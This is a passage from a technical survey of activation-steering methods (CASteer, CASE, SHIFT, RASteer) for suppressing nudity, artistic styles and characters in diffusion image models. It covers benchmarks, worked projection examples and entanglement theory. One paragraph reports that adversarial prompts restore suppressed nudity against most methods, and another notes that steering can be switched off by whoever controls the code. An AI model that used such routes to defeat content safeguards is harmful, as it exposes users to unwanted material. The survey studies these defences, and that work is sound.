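CASteer requires no optimisation, and it needs no labelled images because the prompts serve as labels. For nudity, Gaintseva and colleagues combined 15 descriptions of people with 14 contexts to make 210 pairs, such as "a girl on a beach" and "a girl on a beach, nudity". For objects, they used 50 pairs, such as "mud turtle" and "mud turtle, with Snoopy". Both images in a pair start from the same noise. In the main experiments, they computed the mean difference in activations between paired images at every cross-attention layer and subtracted twice the projection onto it.

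On I2P, removing the nudity direction reduced NudeNet detections from 646 to 12. Restricting the removal to patches with positive scores reduced them to 7. This restricted removal hardly affected images generated from COCO captions. Their CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 31.1, and their FID improved from 14.0 to 13.0.

Suppressing all kinds of inappropriate content at once was much less successful. Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the directions for several categories, which reduced the share of inappropriate images from 48.9% to 25.6%. Sexual content fell from 60.2% to 20.7%, but hateful content fell only from 44.2% to 29.0%. Receler, a method that trains small additional modules in the cross-attention layers, left 27.0% of images inappropriate overall and did slightly better than CASteer in four of the seven categories. Like the h-space vectors, CASteer was less effective against hateful content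 than sexual content, so the near-complete removal of nudity doesn't show that steering can remove an abstract category equally well.

Suppression worked better on artistic styles. GPT-4o, a model that can describe images, recognised Van Gogh's style in 95% of the original pictures and 25% of the steered ones. For four other famous artists, the rate fell only from 95% to 86%. The recognition rate for the living artist Kelly McKernan's style fell from 80% to 5%, while the rate for other modern artists changed little.

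DoCo, a competing method that fine-tunes the model, suppressed Snoopy about as much as CASteer did and affected Mickey Mouse less. CASteer with the restriction to positive scores lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 78.5 to 48.5 and Mickey Mouse's from 74.7 to 70.4. DoCo lowered Snoopy's to 49.1 and kept Mickey Mouse's at 74.4. However, DoCo produced 906 nudity detections, more than the unmodified model. In a user study of Mickey Mouse removal, participants preferred CASteer in 58% of 185 comparisons and SPM, which trains a small adapter, in 5%. In the remaining comparisons, they judged that both methods had removed him completely.

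### Activation subspaces in the weights

CASE, by Moon and colleagues, is a weight-based erasure method that uses activations to decide how to edit the weights. Earlier formula-based edits such as UCE start from prompt embeddings, which stay the same throughout generation. Cross-attention activations also depend on the unfinished image, the timestep and the layer, so they may capture more of the ways a concept can appear.

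To test this, Moon and colleagues trained logistic regressions on features from both sources, using the same six short prompts for the concept, and then tried the classifiers on more varied prompts. Across styles, fictional characters and celebrities, the classifiers using activations recognised about five times as many of the prompts with the concept as the other classifiers did.

To remove Pikachu, for example, CASE runs the model on six prompts such as "a photo of Pikachu", with ten starting noises and ten denoising steps for each. This gives 600 activation vectors per layer after averaging over positions. Singular value decomposition finds the main directions among them, and CASE keeps enough of these to account for 95% of the variation. It does the same for nine other characters that the model should still be able to draw. Let $P_F$ be the projection onto the subspace to forget and $P_R$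 the projection onto the subspace to retain. The edit is

$$E=I-P_F(I-P_R)$$

This leaves any vector $x$ in the retained subspace unchanged, since $(I-P_R)x=0$. Outside that subspace, it removes the part of a vector that lies in the subspace to forget.

In two dimensions, let the direction to forget be $(0.6,\,0.8)$, as in the earlier patch example, and the direction to retain be $(1,\,0)$. Patch A, with activations $(2,\,1)$, has a score of 2 for the concept. CASE first removes the part along the direction to retain, leaving $(0,\,1)$. It then projects that vector onto the direction to forget, which gives $(0.48,\,0.64)$, and subtracts the projection from the original activations. The result is $(1.52,\,0.36)$, with a score of 1.2. An ordinary projection would have lowered the score to 0, but it would also have changed activations that lie entirely along $(1,\,0)$, which CASE leaves unchanged.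 CASE leaves more of the unwanted concept in place when the two directions are more similar.

The retained subspace also protects what prompts with and without the concept have in common. The subspace to forget includes these shared features because CASE doesn't subtract the activations of prompts without the concept. Without retained prompts, CASE still suppressed Pikachu strongly, but the model became much worse at drawing the other characters.

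CASE multiplies the key and value weights of all 16 cross-attention layers by $E$. Each cross-attention activation is a weighted average of values, so editing the value weights is equivalent to multiplying the activation by $E$. Editing the key weights also changes which tokens each image position attends to. Generation takes no longer than with the original weights.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, detections of the three target characters fell from 85.5% to 7.7% of images, while recognition of the other characters fell from 66.3% to 59.8%. Artists' styles were harder to remove, falling from 65.5% to 20.7% of images. On SDXL and Flux, Moon and colleagues tested only characters and used no retained prompts. Edits based on activations again suppressed the target more than edits based on text embeddings.

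### Steering the text stream in Flux

In the first 19 blocks of Flux, text and image tokens attend to one another but remain in separate streams. Konovalova and colleagues shift the text tokens at the end of each of these blocks. They also shift the CLIP embedding of the whole prompt, which influences every block.

They steer a block's output, $X+R$, where $X$ is the block's input and $R$ is the update the block adds to it. A shift in $X+R$ can correct both terms, whereas correcting only $R$ would leave the concept from earlier blocks in $X$.

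Their prompt pairs follow the same pattern as CASteer's, but they compute a separate mean difference for each of the 512 text token positions. SHIFT then subtracts a multiple $\alpha$ of the direction:

$$\alpha=\gamma\,c\,\eta$$

Here $\gamma$ is a base strength, and $c$ is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the prompt and the concept's name, which SHIFT keeps between 0 and 0.15. The factor $\eta$ is approximately the odds, $p/(1-p)$, up to a maximum of 20, where $p$ is the probability that a linear SVM assigns to the concept. For example, $p=0.5$ gives about 1 and $p=0.9$ gives about 9. An unrelated prompt therefore receives little or no shift. Finally, SHIFT rescales each token's activations to their original length.

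On the four-step version, Flux.1 schnell, the number of NudeNet detections on I2P fell from 612 to 105. FID for COCO captions rose from 31.6 to 31.9, and the CLIP score fell from 31.6 to 31.5. Detections of female breasts and genitals fell from 190 to 22, but detections of male ones rose from 10 to 12. The other 71 of the 105 detections were of body parts such as bellies, armpits and buttocks. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, another diffusion transformer, detections fell from 267 to 29 without a loss of quality on COCO.

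SHIFT also suppresses nudity when the prompt doesn't explicitly mention it. Of the 4,703 I2P prompts, only one contains the word "nudity", and 72 refer to nudity explicitly even under a generous definition. On the other prompts, SHIFT reduced nudity detections in Flux.1 dev, the 28-step version, from about 544 to 146.

Konovalova and colleagues also suppressed seven kinds of inappropriate content at once by adding their shifts together. This reduced the share of inappropriate images in Flux.1 schnell from 40.6% to 14.0%, while the CLIP score for COCO captions fell from 31.6 to 30.8. Small details were harder to remove. At the highest strength they tested, glasses remained in 52% of images, down from 93%, and smiles in 47%, down from 72%. Stronger shifts also changed more of the image outside the target.

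#### One direction for all timesteps

SHIFT computes its direction at the first denoising step and uses it throughout. For Snoopy, this lowered the CLIP score from 28.0 to 18.7, the same as using a separate direction for each of the four steps. However, the separate directions became less similar to the first one in later steps, and even at the second step the lowest cosine similarity for any concept and block was 0.26.

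The single direction works mainly because the early steps matter most. Steering only the first two steps gave a score of 18.8, while steering only the last two gave 26.5, the same as shifting the prompt embedding alone. The text had already had most of its influence on the image by the last two steps, so an inaccurate direction there could do little harm. A direction from the four-step model also worked in the 28-step model, where it left 156 detections of nudity, compared with 152 for the 28-step model's own direction.

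Results from different blocks again show that linear classifiers can detect a concept where steering has little effect. The classifiers identified Snoopy perfectly in held-out prompts at all 19 blocks, although each test had only 16 samples. Steering blocks 0 to 6 lowered the CLIP score to 21.7, but steering blocks 12 to 18 lowered it only to 26.2, barely below the 26.5 from the prompt embedding.

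#### The classifier's normal vector against the mean difference

Konovalova and colleagues also compared an SVM's normal vector with mean differences in Flux, using a version of SHIFT that steers the attention outputs. At the same strength, the normal vector lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.3 to 23.9, a mean difference averaged over tokens lowered it to 22.8, and separate mean differences for each token lowered it to 15.9. Most of the advantage over the normal vector therefore came from treating the tokens separately. The normal vector and the averaged mean difference had similar effects on five other concepts. One target is too few to establish which is generally better, but the result shows that a classifier's normal vector can suppress a concept in a large diffusion transformer.

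The classifier was more useful for setting the strength. In the same version of SHIFT, it reduced NudeNet detections from 230 to 122 at the same base strength. Its effect on image quality is less clear, because the paper gives FID scores of both 33.9 and 68.7 for what appears to be the same setting.

### Comparison with weight-based erasure

The papers on CASteer and SHIFT both compare steering with weight-based erasure on I2P. The table gives the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected. Only figures in the same column are directly comparable.

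| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Flux.1 schnell | Flux.1 dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 646 | 612 | 605 |
| Concept Ablation | 838 | 342 | 344 |
| ESD | 121 | 426 | 506 |
| UCE | 182 | 364 | 173 |
| MACE | 109 | – | 256 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23 | – | – |
| EraseAnything | – | 408 | 199 |
| Steering | 7 (CASteer) | 105 (SHIFT) | 152 (SHIFT) |

Steering has the lowest count in every column, but its lead varies greatly. On Flux.1 schnell, SHIFT left less than a third as many detections as the best weight-based method. On Flux.1 dev, it left 152, compared with 173 for UCE. Konovalova and colleagues point out that some competing methods were designed for older models and have no recommended settings for Flux. Better settings might therefore narrow the gap. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, AdvUnlearn came fairly close to CASteer with 23 detections, but its CLIP score for COCO captions was 28.1,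 compared with 31.1 for CASteer.

Moon and colleagues used a different benchmark, the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, which also measures how well a model keeps related concepts. Their comparison doesn't include CASteer or SHIFT. It does include AdaVD, which removes a projection from the cross-attention values during generation and leaves the weights alone. These are the results for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.5:

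| Method | Images with nudity | Related concepts kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 37.7% | 60.9% | 13.2 |
| ESD | 15.2% | 12.4% | 15.7 |
| Receler | 14.9% | 32.7% | 15.9 |
| MACE | 6.0% | 13.3% | 22.2 |
| UCE | 19.6% | 57.1% | 14.0 |
| AdaVD | 38.2% | 59.3% | 14.3 |
| CASE | 1.6% | 40.2% | 14.3 |

CASE removed the most nudity but lost about a third of the related concepts, probably in part because it had no retained subspace for nudity. AdaVD had no effect on nudity, but with ordinary prompts it left the target characters in 3.7% of images, compared with 7.7% for CASE, and preserved other characters slightly better. How well a method works therefore depends on the concept as well as on whether the method edits the weights.

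Reworded or adversarial prompts can bring back some of what these methods suppress. In the most successful attack that Moon and colleagues tried, nudity returned in 34.7% of attempts against CASE and in 83% to 100% of attempts against seven other methods.

Steering usually takes less time to set up than fine-tuning. Preparing SHIFT to suppress nudity took 15.8 minutes on one graphics card, about half of it spent fitting the classifiers. EraseAnything, a fine-tuning method designed for Flux, took 48 minutes per concept. SHIFT stores 243 megabytes for each concept, mostly classifiers, and adds some computation for every image. CASE and the version of CASteer that can be merged into the model's weights add no computation during generation.

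Steering is also easy to reverse because it leaves the original weights intact. A company can change its strength or apply it only to some users, but anyone who controls the model's code can switch it off. SHIFT therefore suits a hosted service, where users can send prompts but can't change the code, and it offers little protection once people can download the model. Copies of edited weights keep the suppression, although anyone with the original weights can use those instead.

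### Directions shared by text and images

Some newer models generate both text and images with the same weights, so a direction found in one medium might also work in the other. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) tested this in UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid. These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text and images one token at a time, and they don't use diffusion.

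For each of eight concepts, the researchers computed one mean-difference direction from 100 pairs of short texts, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and another from 100 pairs of edited images. They then added each direction to the activations during both kinds of generation. A language model compared the steered and unsteered outputs without labels showing which was which.

In UniAR's middle layers, directions from text steered images 84% as strongly as directions from images did. Directions from images steered text 74% as strongly as directions from text did. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, directions from text often steered images better than directions from images, mainly because the directions from images were weak. Emotion transferred well both ways, but the concepts of left and right hardly transferred.

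The text and image activations remained far apart. In UniAR, Zeng and colleagues found that the average activation for happy images was over ten times farther from the average for happy sentences than from the average for sad images. Even so, the change from sad to happy pointed in a similar direction for text and images, with a cosine similarity of 0.47. For size, depth and position, the similarity was close to zero.

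A direction from colloquial to formal English, a concept that exists only in language, even transferred to images, where it gave people more formal clothes. If harmful concepts behave the same way, developers could find their directions using pairs of sentences, which are easier to make than matching pairs of images. Zeng and colleagues tested attributes such as age, colour and cleanness, but did not test removing harmful content. An earlier study of BAGEL, a model with separate weights for language and image generation, found transfer only from text to images.

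## Overlap between the directions of different concepts

Concepts are entangled when moving along one concept's direction also changes another concept in the image. Entanglement causes side effects when a concept is suppressed. For example, CASteer also weakened Mickey Mouse when it suppressed Snoopy, and CASE lost about a third of the concepts related to nudity.

The angle between two directions gives a first estimate of how much a shift along one affects the other concept. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are unit vectors, a shift of length $\alpha$ along $u_1$ changes the score for $u_2$ by $\alpha\,u_1^{\top}u_2$, which is $\alpha$ times their cosine similarity. With a cosine similarity of 0.6, a shift of 10 changes the other score by 6. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) goes further and defines two directions as entangled if they are not perpendicular. But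 the score measures only the activations, so a change in the score may not produce a corresponding change in the image.

### Where entanglement comes from

Some of the overlap comes from the labelled examples, as with glasses and age earlier. If 70% of the people with glasses are old, compared with 30% of those without, the mean difference for glasses is $g+0.4\,o$, where $g$ is the change in activations that glasses cause and $o$ is the change that old age causes. In the CelebA portraits, "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" often occur together, and *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar directions for them.

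Better labelling can fix this, because the age term disappears when both groups have equal shares of old people. The balance may not have to be exact for a classifier. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on sentences in which they controlled how often two concepts occurred together. The classifiers identified the concepts about equally well until the correlation passed 0.5. If two concepts always occur together, however, nothing in the examples can separate them.

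Other entanglement comes from what the diffusion model learned. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts with words that often accompany "horse" in image captions, such as "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack", but didn't mention the horse itself. Stable Diffusion 1.4 still drew a horse in 75.5% of the images. It drew a castle in only 9.5% of the images when prompted with words such as "moat" and "drawbridge". Labeled examples of jockeys without horses and horses without jockeys could give a researcher a cleaner horse direction, but the model would still tend to put a horse under a jockey because new labels don't change its weights.

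Finally, concepts can overlap in meaning. A pony has nearly all the features of a horse, and every mare is a horse, so no set of examples can include mares that aren't horses. Toxic text likewise tends to have negative sentiment. Labelling can't remove this kind of overlap, and a direction for "horse" that had nothing in common with "mare" would represent horses poorly.

### Subtracting one direction from another

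The standard remedy removes from one direction the part that lies along another. Let $v_1$ be the direction for glasses and $v_2$ the direction for age. The goal is a vector $v_1-k\,v_2$ that is perpendicular to $v_2$. Setting $(v_1-k\,v_2)^{\top}v_2=0$ gives $k=v_1^{\top}v_2/\lVert v_2\rVert^2$, so the new direction is

$$v_{1\perp2}=v_1-\frac{v_1^{\top}v_2}{\lVert v_2\rVert^2}\,v_2$$

Shen and colleagues had used this for GANs, and Haas and colleagues brought it to h-space. To protect several concepts at once, they put the directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$ into the columns of a matrix $V$ and project the target's direction $v_0$ away from all of them:

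$$v=\left[I-V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}\right]v_0$$

The inverse matters because the protected directions usually overlap with one another. Take $v_0=(1,1,1)$, $v_1=(1,0,0)$ and $v_2=(1,1,0)$. Subtracting the projections of $v_0$ onto $v_1$ and $v_2$ separately gives $(-1,0,1)$, which isn't perpendicular to $v_1$ because this subtracts their shared part twice. The formula gives $(0,0,1)$, which is perpendicular to both $v_1$ and $v_2$.

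Projection also shortens the direction. If two unit vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, removing one's component from the other leaves a vector of length 0.8, but at a similarity of 0.95 the length is only 0.31. The user then has to scale up this short vector, which also amplifies any estimation errors in it.

The direction being subtracted may be contaminated too. Suppose glasses alone change the activations by $(1,0)$ and age alone by $(0,1)$, and half the people are old and half wear glasses. With the shares above, the mean differences are $(1,\,0.4)$ for glasses and $(0.4,\,1)$ for age. Removing the glasses direction's component along the age direction gives $(0.72,\,-0.29)$. For the same effect on glasses, this new direction makes people younger by as much as the original made them older. Using the true age direction $(0,1)$ would have given the correct glasses direction $(1,0)$.

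### A test on five facial attributes

Haas and colleagues tested projection on a model trained on CelebA faces. They scored generated faces with an attribute classifier and computed each original direction as the mean difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring faces. They then edited 100 random faces with the original and projected directions, and repeated the experiment ten times with different seeds. To measure the change in each attribute, they used CLIP with pairs of descriptions such as "A person wearing glasses" and "A person". Each cell below gives the change before and after projection.

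| Edit | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.31 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.03 |
| Glasses | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.32 → 0.38 | 0.68 → 0.13 | 0.66 → 0.07 | 0.14 → 0.36 |
| Age | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.74 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.16 | 0.18 → 0.04 |
| Gender | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.08 | 0.66 → 0.39 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| Hat | 0.42 → 0.13 | 0.39 → 0.03 | 0.37 → 0.02 | 0.66 → 0.02 | 0.41 → 0.44 |

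Before projection, only two of the five directions, age and gender, had their largest effect on their own attribute. The glasses direction, for example, changed age and gender about twice as much as it changed glasses. After projection, all five directions had their largest effect on their own attribute. The average side effect fell from 0.36 to about 0.12, while the average intended effect fell only from 0.48 to 0.41.

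But some side effects remained. The age edit still changed glasses by 0.38, hardly less than before, and the glasses edit's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36, almost as large as its effect on glasses. Errors like these could come from contaminated directions or from CLIP, which may tend to associate old faces with glasses. All the changes in the table are positive, which suggests they are absolute values. If so, they don't show whether an edit that used to age people now makes them look younger.

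### Adjusting all the directions together

Projection changes one direction and treats the other as correct. Erogullari and colleagues instead adjust all the directions at once. If the rows of $C$ are the unit-length directions, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}+\alpha\,\lVert CC^{\top}-I\rVert_F^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}$ measures how well each direction fits its own concept. The second term adds up the squared cosine similarities between different directions. In the example with glasses and age, turning both directions away from each other by the same angle until they are perpendicular gives $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the true answer. This works because the contamination was equal and the true directions were perpendicular. For "horse" and "pony" the same procedure would push both directions away from the truth.

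In image classifiers, a moderate $\alpha$ made the 40 CelebA directions almost perpendicular and slightly improved average AUROC, but a very large $\alpha$ severely reduced it. Detection improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young".

Erogullari and colleagues also steered a diffusion autoencoder, which generates a face from a compact code. Moving the code along the original "necktie" direction added a tie but also a moustache and glasses. The adjusted direction added only the tie, though the paper shows this only in example pictures. To test removal, they added a timestamp to 40% of the blond portraits and 0.5% of the others, and made a white box much more common in pictures with a timestamp. An image classifier learned to rely on the timestamp. Subtracting the original timestamp direction from the classifier's activations made it much less accurate on clean portraits, while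 the adjusted direction reduced its reliance on the timestamp without this loss of accuracy.

### Keeping chosen concepts during suppression

In *RASteer*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use projection to suppress concepts in Stable Diffusion. They start from the version of CASteer that steers only patches with positive scores. When they used that version to suppress the video-game character Sonic, 65% of the activations from Snoopy pictures also had scores above the threshold, and 21% of the activations from Sonic pictures did not.

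RASteer computes a mean-difference direction for each concept to keep, and finds perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace. With these as the columns of $U$, the overlap with the unwanted concept's unit direction $f$ is

$$o=\lVert U^{\top}f\rVert^2$$

This is 0 if $f$ is perpendicular to the subspace and 1 if it lies inside it. RASteer then removes a fraction $1-o$ of the shared part and rescales the rest to length 1:

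$$d=\frac{f-(1-o)\,UU^{\top}f}{\lVert f-(1-o)\,UU^{\top}f\rVert}$$

It calculates $o$ separately for each layer and timestep, and $d$ takes the place of $f$ in CASteer.

In the earlier patch example, $f=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and the direction to keep was $(1,0)$. The overlap is 0.36, so RASteer removes 64% of the shared part, which gives $d=(0.26,\,0.97)$. The table shows the result of subtracting each patch's projection once. The second patch, at $(3,0)$, contains only the concept to keep.

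| Direction subtracted | Patch A's remaining score on $f$ | Movement of the patch at $(3,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original, $(0.6,\,0.8)$ | 0 | 1.8 |
| RASteer, $(0.26,\,0.97)$ | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Full projection, $(0,\,1)$ | 1.2 | 0 |

The rule protects other concepts least when they overlap most with the target. At $o=0.9$ it removes only a tenth of the shared part, and $d$ is almost identical to $f$. Full projection would protect the other concepts, but the new direction would have a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with $f$, so the edit might no longer remove the target.

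Wu and colleagues compared RASteer with CASteer on Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID here measures how much the steered model's images of a concept differ from the unsteered model's images of it.

| Measure | CASteer | RASteer |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed body parts on I2P (612 without suppression) | 24 | 13 |
| Mickey Mouse recognised while suppressing Snoopy | 94.6% | 99.6% |
| FID for Mickey Mouse while suppressing Snoopy | 180 | 82 |
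| Snoopy recognised while suppressing three characters | 40.4% | 13.3% |
| Rembrandt's style recognised while suppressing it | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| FID for Van Gogh's style while suppressing Rembrandt's | 310 | 184 |

For nudity, the only concepts to keep were "person", "dog", "car", "pizza", "train" and "bench", yet images generated from ordinary COCO captions also changed less than with CASteer, so the protection extended beyond the listed concepts. However, CASteer's own paper reported 7 detections on I2P, so the gap between 24 and 13 detections partly reflects how Wu and colleagues ran CASteer.

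In the ablations, RASteer without the directions to keep still drew a recognisable Snoopy in 25.4% of images. Full projection reduced this to 12.1%, and adjusting the amount of projection to the overlap reduced it only a little further, to 10.8%. The gain for Van Gogh is uncertain. His style remained recognisable in 32.9% of RASteer's images, compared with 51.7% without the directions to keep, but the figure for CASteer was 33.3%. Full projection reduced it to 11.2%, although, judging by the CLIP score, those images were closer to his style.

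Protecting other concepts improves removal of the target concept. Wu and colleagues argue that the shared part of the direction makes the score less specific to the target, so the score picks out the right patches more reliably without it.

### A limit on removal and preservation

Wang and colleagues ask how far any method can remove a concept and keep its neighbours when they all occupy the same part of activation space. This is a harder case than separating two different characters, such as Snoopy and Mickey Mouse.

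They represent a concept by its activation region, the set of activations from all prompts that make the model draw it. They record the output of the cross-attention layer at the U-Net's bottleneck halfway through generation and average it over image positions. Let $R_c$ contain every point within a distance $\rho$ of concept $c$'s activations. The entanglement coefficient of a target concept $u$ is the share of its region that other concepts also occupy:

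$$\kappa=\frac{\text{vol}\left(R_u\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}R_c\right)}{\text{vol}(R_u)}$$

Nobody can compute such volumes in a space with so many dimensions. Wang and colleagues therefore use 50 prompts for each concept and calculate the fraction of the target's activations that lie close to at least one activation from a neighbouring concept. "Close" means no farther than the median distance between pairs of the target's own activations. The fraction is 0.89 for "dog", 0.82 for "bear", 0.81 for "horse", 0.77 for "cat" and 0.27 for "castle".

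However, many of the neighbours are kinds of the target concept. Mares cover 78% of the horse region, while donkeys cover 41% and zebras 30%. The neighbours of "dog" are "puppy", "labrador", "husky", "beagle" and "retriever". Suppressing dogs includes suppressing labradors, so part of the conflict between suppressing a concept and preserving its neighbours comes from the request itself. The estimate also depends on the denoising step. For "castle" it is 0.77 at step 10 of 50 and 0.27 at step 25, although the ranking of the concepts is fairly stable.

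#### The theorem

Suppose that after the edit no prompt produces the target with a probability above $\varepsilon$, and that the activations for other concepts move by less than $\gamma$ on average. Suppose also that moving the activations by a distance of 1 changes the probability of drawing a concept by at most $L$. The theorem states that

$$\gamma\;\geq\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

The proof begins with a prompt that always produces a horse before the edit. To reduce the probability of a horse from 1 to at most $\varepsilon$, the edit must move the prompt's activations by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. If a share $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts have activations in the same region, and the edit moves them just as far, then activations for other concepts move by at least $\kappa$ times this distance on average. Wang and colleagues estimate $L$ at 0.174 from pairs of similar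 and dissimilar prompts. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the edit must therefore move horse activations by at least about 5.5 and activations for other concepts by an average of at least 4.4.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions in the middle step. Other concepts share 81% of the horse region, but this doesn't mean that 81% of other prompts land there, and prompts for teapots and violins almost never will. An edit that removes horses also doesn't have to move a donkey's activations, even if they lie near a horse's. The theorem limits only the movement of activations. $L$ sets the most that an image can change for a given movement, but the image might not change at all. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect a trade-off but doesn't prove that pictures of donkeys must get worse.

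#### The experiments

The experiments provide more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on the five concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with an image classifier based on CLIP as the judge. These are the averages for some of them:

| Method | Target absent when named | Target drawn from context words | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
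| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

SEOT changes the prompt's embedding during generation, and STEREO fine-tunes the model against prompts that bring the concept back. None of the thirteen methods averaged both more than 90% on removal and more than 80% on neighbours, though a few exceeded both figures on individual concepts with little overlap. SEOT, for example, removed castles from 98% of images and kept 98% of their neighbours.

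The evidence for a link with $\kappa$ is weaker. The share of neighbours that STEREO kept fell steadily from 32% for "castle" to 2% for "dog". But STEREO lost two thirds of the neighbours even for "castle", which has little overlap, and this suggests an imprecise method as much as entanglement. The trend was much weaker across five further concepts with $\kappa$ from 0.37 to 0.83, where the average share of neighbours kept by four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%.

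Wang and colleagues say that the theorem covers activation steering as well as unlearning, because it doesn't depend on how the model was changed. This is true if steering meets the theorem's assumptions. But none of the thirteen methods subtracts a mean-difference direction. The closest is SAeUron, which switches off features of a sparse autoencoder during generation. It kept only 59.0% of neighbours and still drew the target from context words in 27.6% of images. RASteer's good results don't refute the theorem, since Wu and colleagues tested distinct characters and artists rather than closely related concepts such as horses and mares.

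### Perpendicular directions and independent effects

Suppose that two directions are exactly perpendicular. A shift along one then leaves the score on the other unchanged at the edited layer, but the later layers can still mix their effects. Haas and colleagues describe the response of the network to small shifts with the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives:

$$J_t=\frac{\partial\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,h_t)}{\partial h_t}$$

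A small shift $v$ in h-space changes the predicted noise by about $J_t v$. The resulting changes for two perpendicular shifts need not be perpendicular. With

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

the shifts $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ become $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which are 45 degrees apart. If the first output number controls the smile, both shifts change it. This can happen even in a purely linear network.

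Another problem is that $J_t$ depends on the activations when the network is nonlinear. Suppose the later layers calculate the smile as $x$ and the apparent age as $y+x^2$ from the activations $(x,y)$. For an image at $(0,0)$, a shift of 0.1 along the smile direction changes the age by only 0.01, but a shift of 2 changes it by 4. For an image at $(1,0)$, a shift of 0.1 changes the age by 0.21. Two directions can therefore seem independent in tests with small shifts but interfere at the large shifts that suppression needs, and the amount of interference can differ between faces.

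Haas and colleagues also used the Jacobian to find the perpendicular shifts that most change the predicted noise for one image. Some of these shifts opened the mouth or raised the eyebrows, and they had similar effects on other faces. For these shifts in particular, the immediate changes in the predicted noise are also perpendicular. Two of them can still affect the same attribute, because two perpendicular patterns of pixels can both make a face look older.

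In experiments on language models, Mueller and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject. Most features responded to only one of these concepts, but steering with a feature often changed several. On average, the effect on the intended concept was only 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined effect on the others. Steering with two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects came from individual features affecting several concepts, not from interactions between features.

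The angle between two directions is still somewhat informative. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four language models towards and away from seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal. The cosine similarity between two behaviours' directions predicted only modestly how steering one behaviour changed the other.

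## Whether a concept is a single straight direction

Measuring the angle between two concepts assumes that each of them has a single direction. The assumption comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a network encodes a concept as a direction, or a flat subspace, in its activations. Researchers use the name for claims of different strength. Let $u$ be a unit vector, $a$ the activations for an image, and $g(a)$ the strength of the concept in the picture that the model makes from them. The claims are:

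- The concept is linearly readable along $u$: a threshold on $u^{\top}a$ detects it.
- Moving along $u$ changes only this concept. Every other concept is as strong at $a+\alpha u$ as at $a$.
- Equal moves give equal changes. For every image and every $\alpha$, $g(a+\alpha u)-g(a)=k\alpha$, with the same constant $k$.

A concept can be readable and still fail the other two tests. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) give the example of the days of the week, which lie on a circle in language models. If the circle's radius is 1, each day scores 1 along its own direction and every other day scores at most 0.62, so a threshold can pick out any day. But with Monday at $(1,\,0)$ and Tuesday at $(0.62,\,0.78)$, the shift from Monday to Tuesday is $(-0.38,\,0.78)$. Adding it to Thursday, at $(-0.90,\,0.43)$, gives $(-1.28,\,1.22)$, which is well outside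 the circle, in a direction between Wednesday and Thursday, and far from Friday.

In h-space, scaling a single shift changes the strength of a smile, which suggests that equal steps in one direction work for some facial attributes. The evidence for other concepts is more mixed.

### The argument of Concept Algebra

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, argue that flat subspaces follow from probability theory, whatever the architecture of the network. Their argument concerns the model's output instead of its activations. For a noisy image $y$ and a prompt $x$, the output gives the score

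$$s(y)=\nabla_y\log p(y\mid x)$$

The score here is a vector pointing in the direction that most increases the probability of $y$ given the prompt, not a classifier's score. The denoising network predicts noise equal to this vector times a factor that depends only on the timestep.

Wang and colleagues assume that a person captions a picture by first summarising it as a set of concepts. A prompt therefore corresponds to a probability distribution over concept values. For example, "a nurse" specifies the profession but not the person's sex. They also assume that the model has learned the true distribution of images for each prompt, and they consider only concept distributions in which the two concepts of interest, $Z$ and $W$, are independent.

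The most demanding premise is causal separability, which requires that one could generate the part of the image that shows $Z$ without knowing $W$, and the part that shows $W$ without knowing $Z$, then combine the two with the rest of the image. Style and subject roughly satisfy this, but sex and species don't. A male deer has antlers and a man doesn't, so one can't draw "male" without knowing the species.

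If the premise holds, the probability of an image is a product:

$$p(y)=p_Z(y)\,p_W(y)\,r(y)$$

The last factor, $r$, depends on neither concept. A logarithm turns the product into a sum, and so the score is a sum too:

$$s(y)=s_Z(y)+s_W(y)+s_r(y)$$

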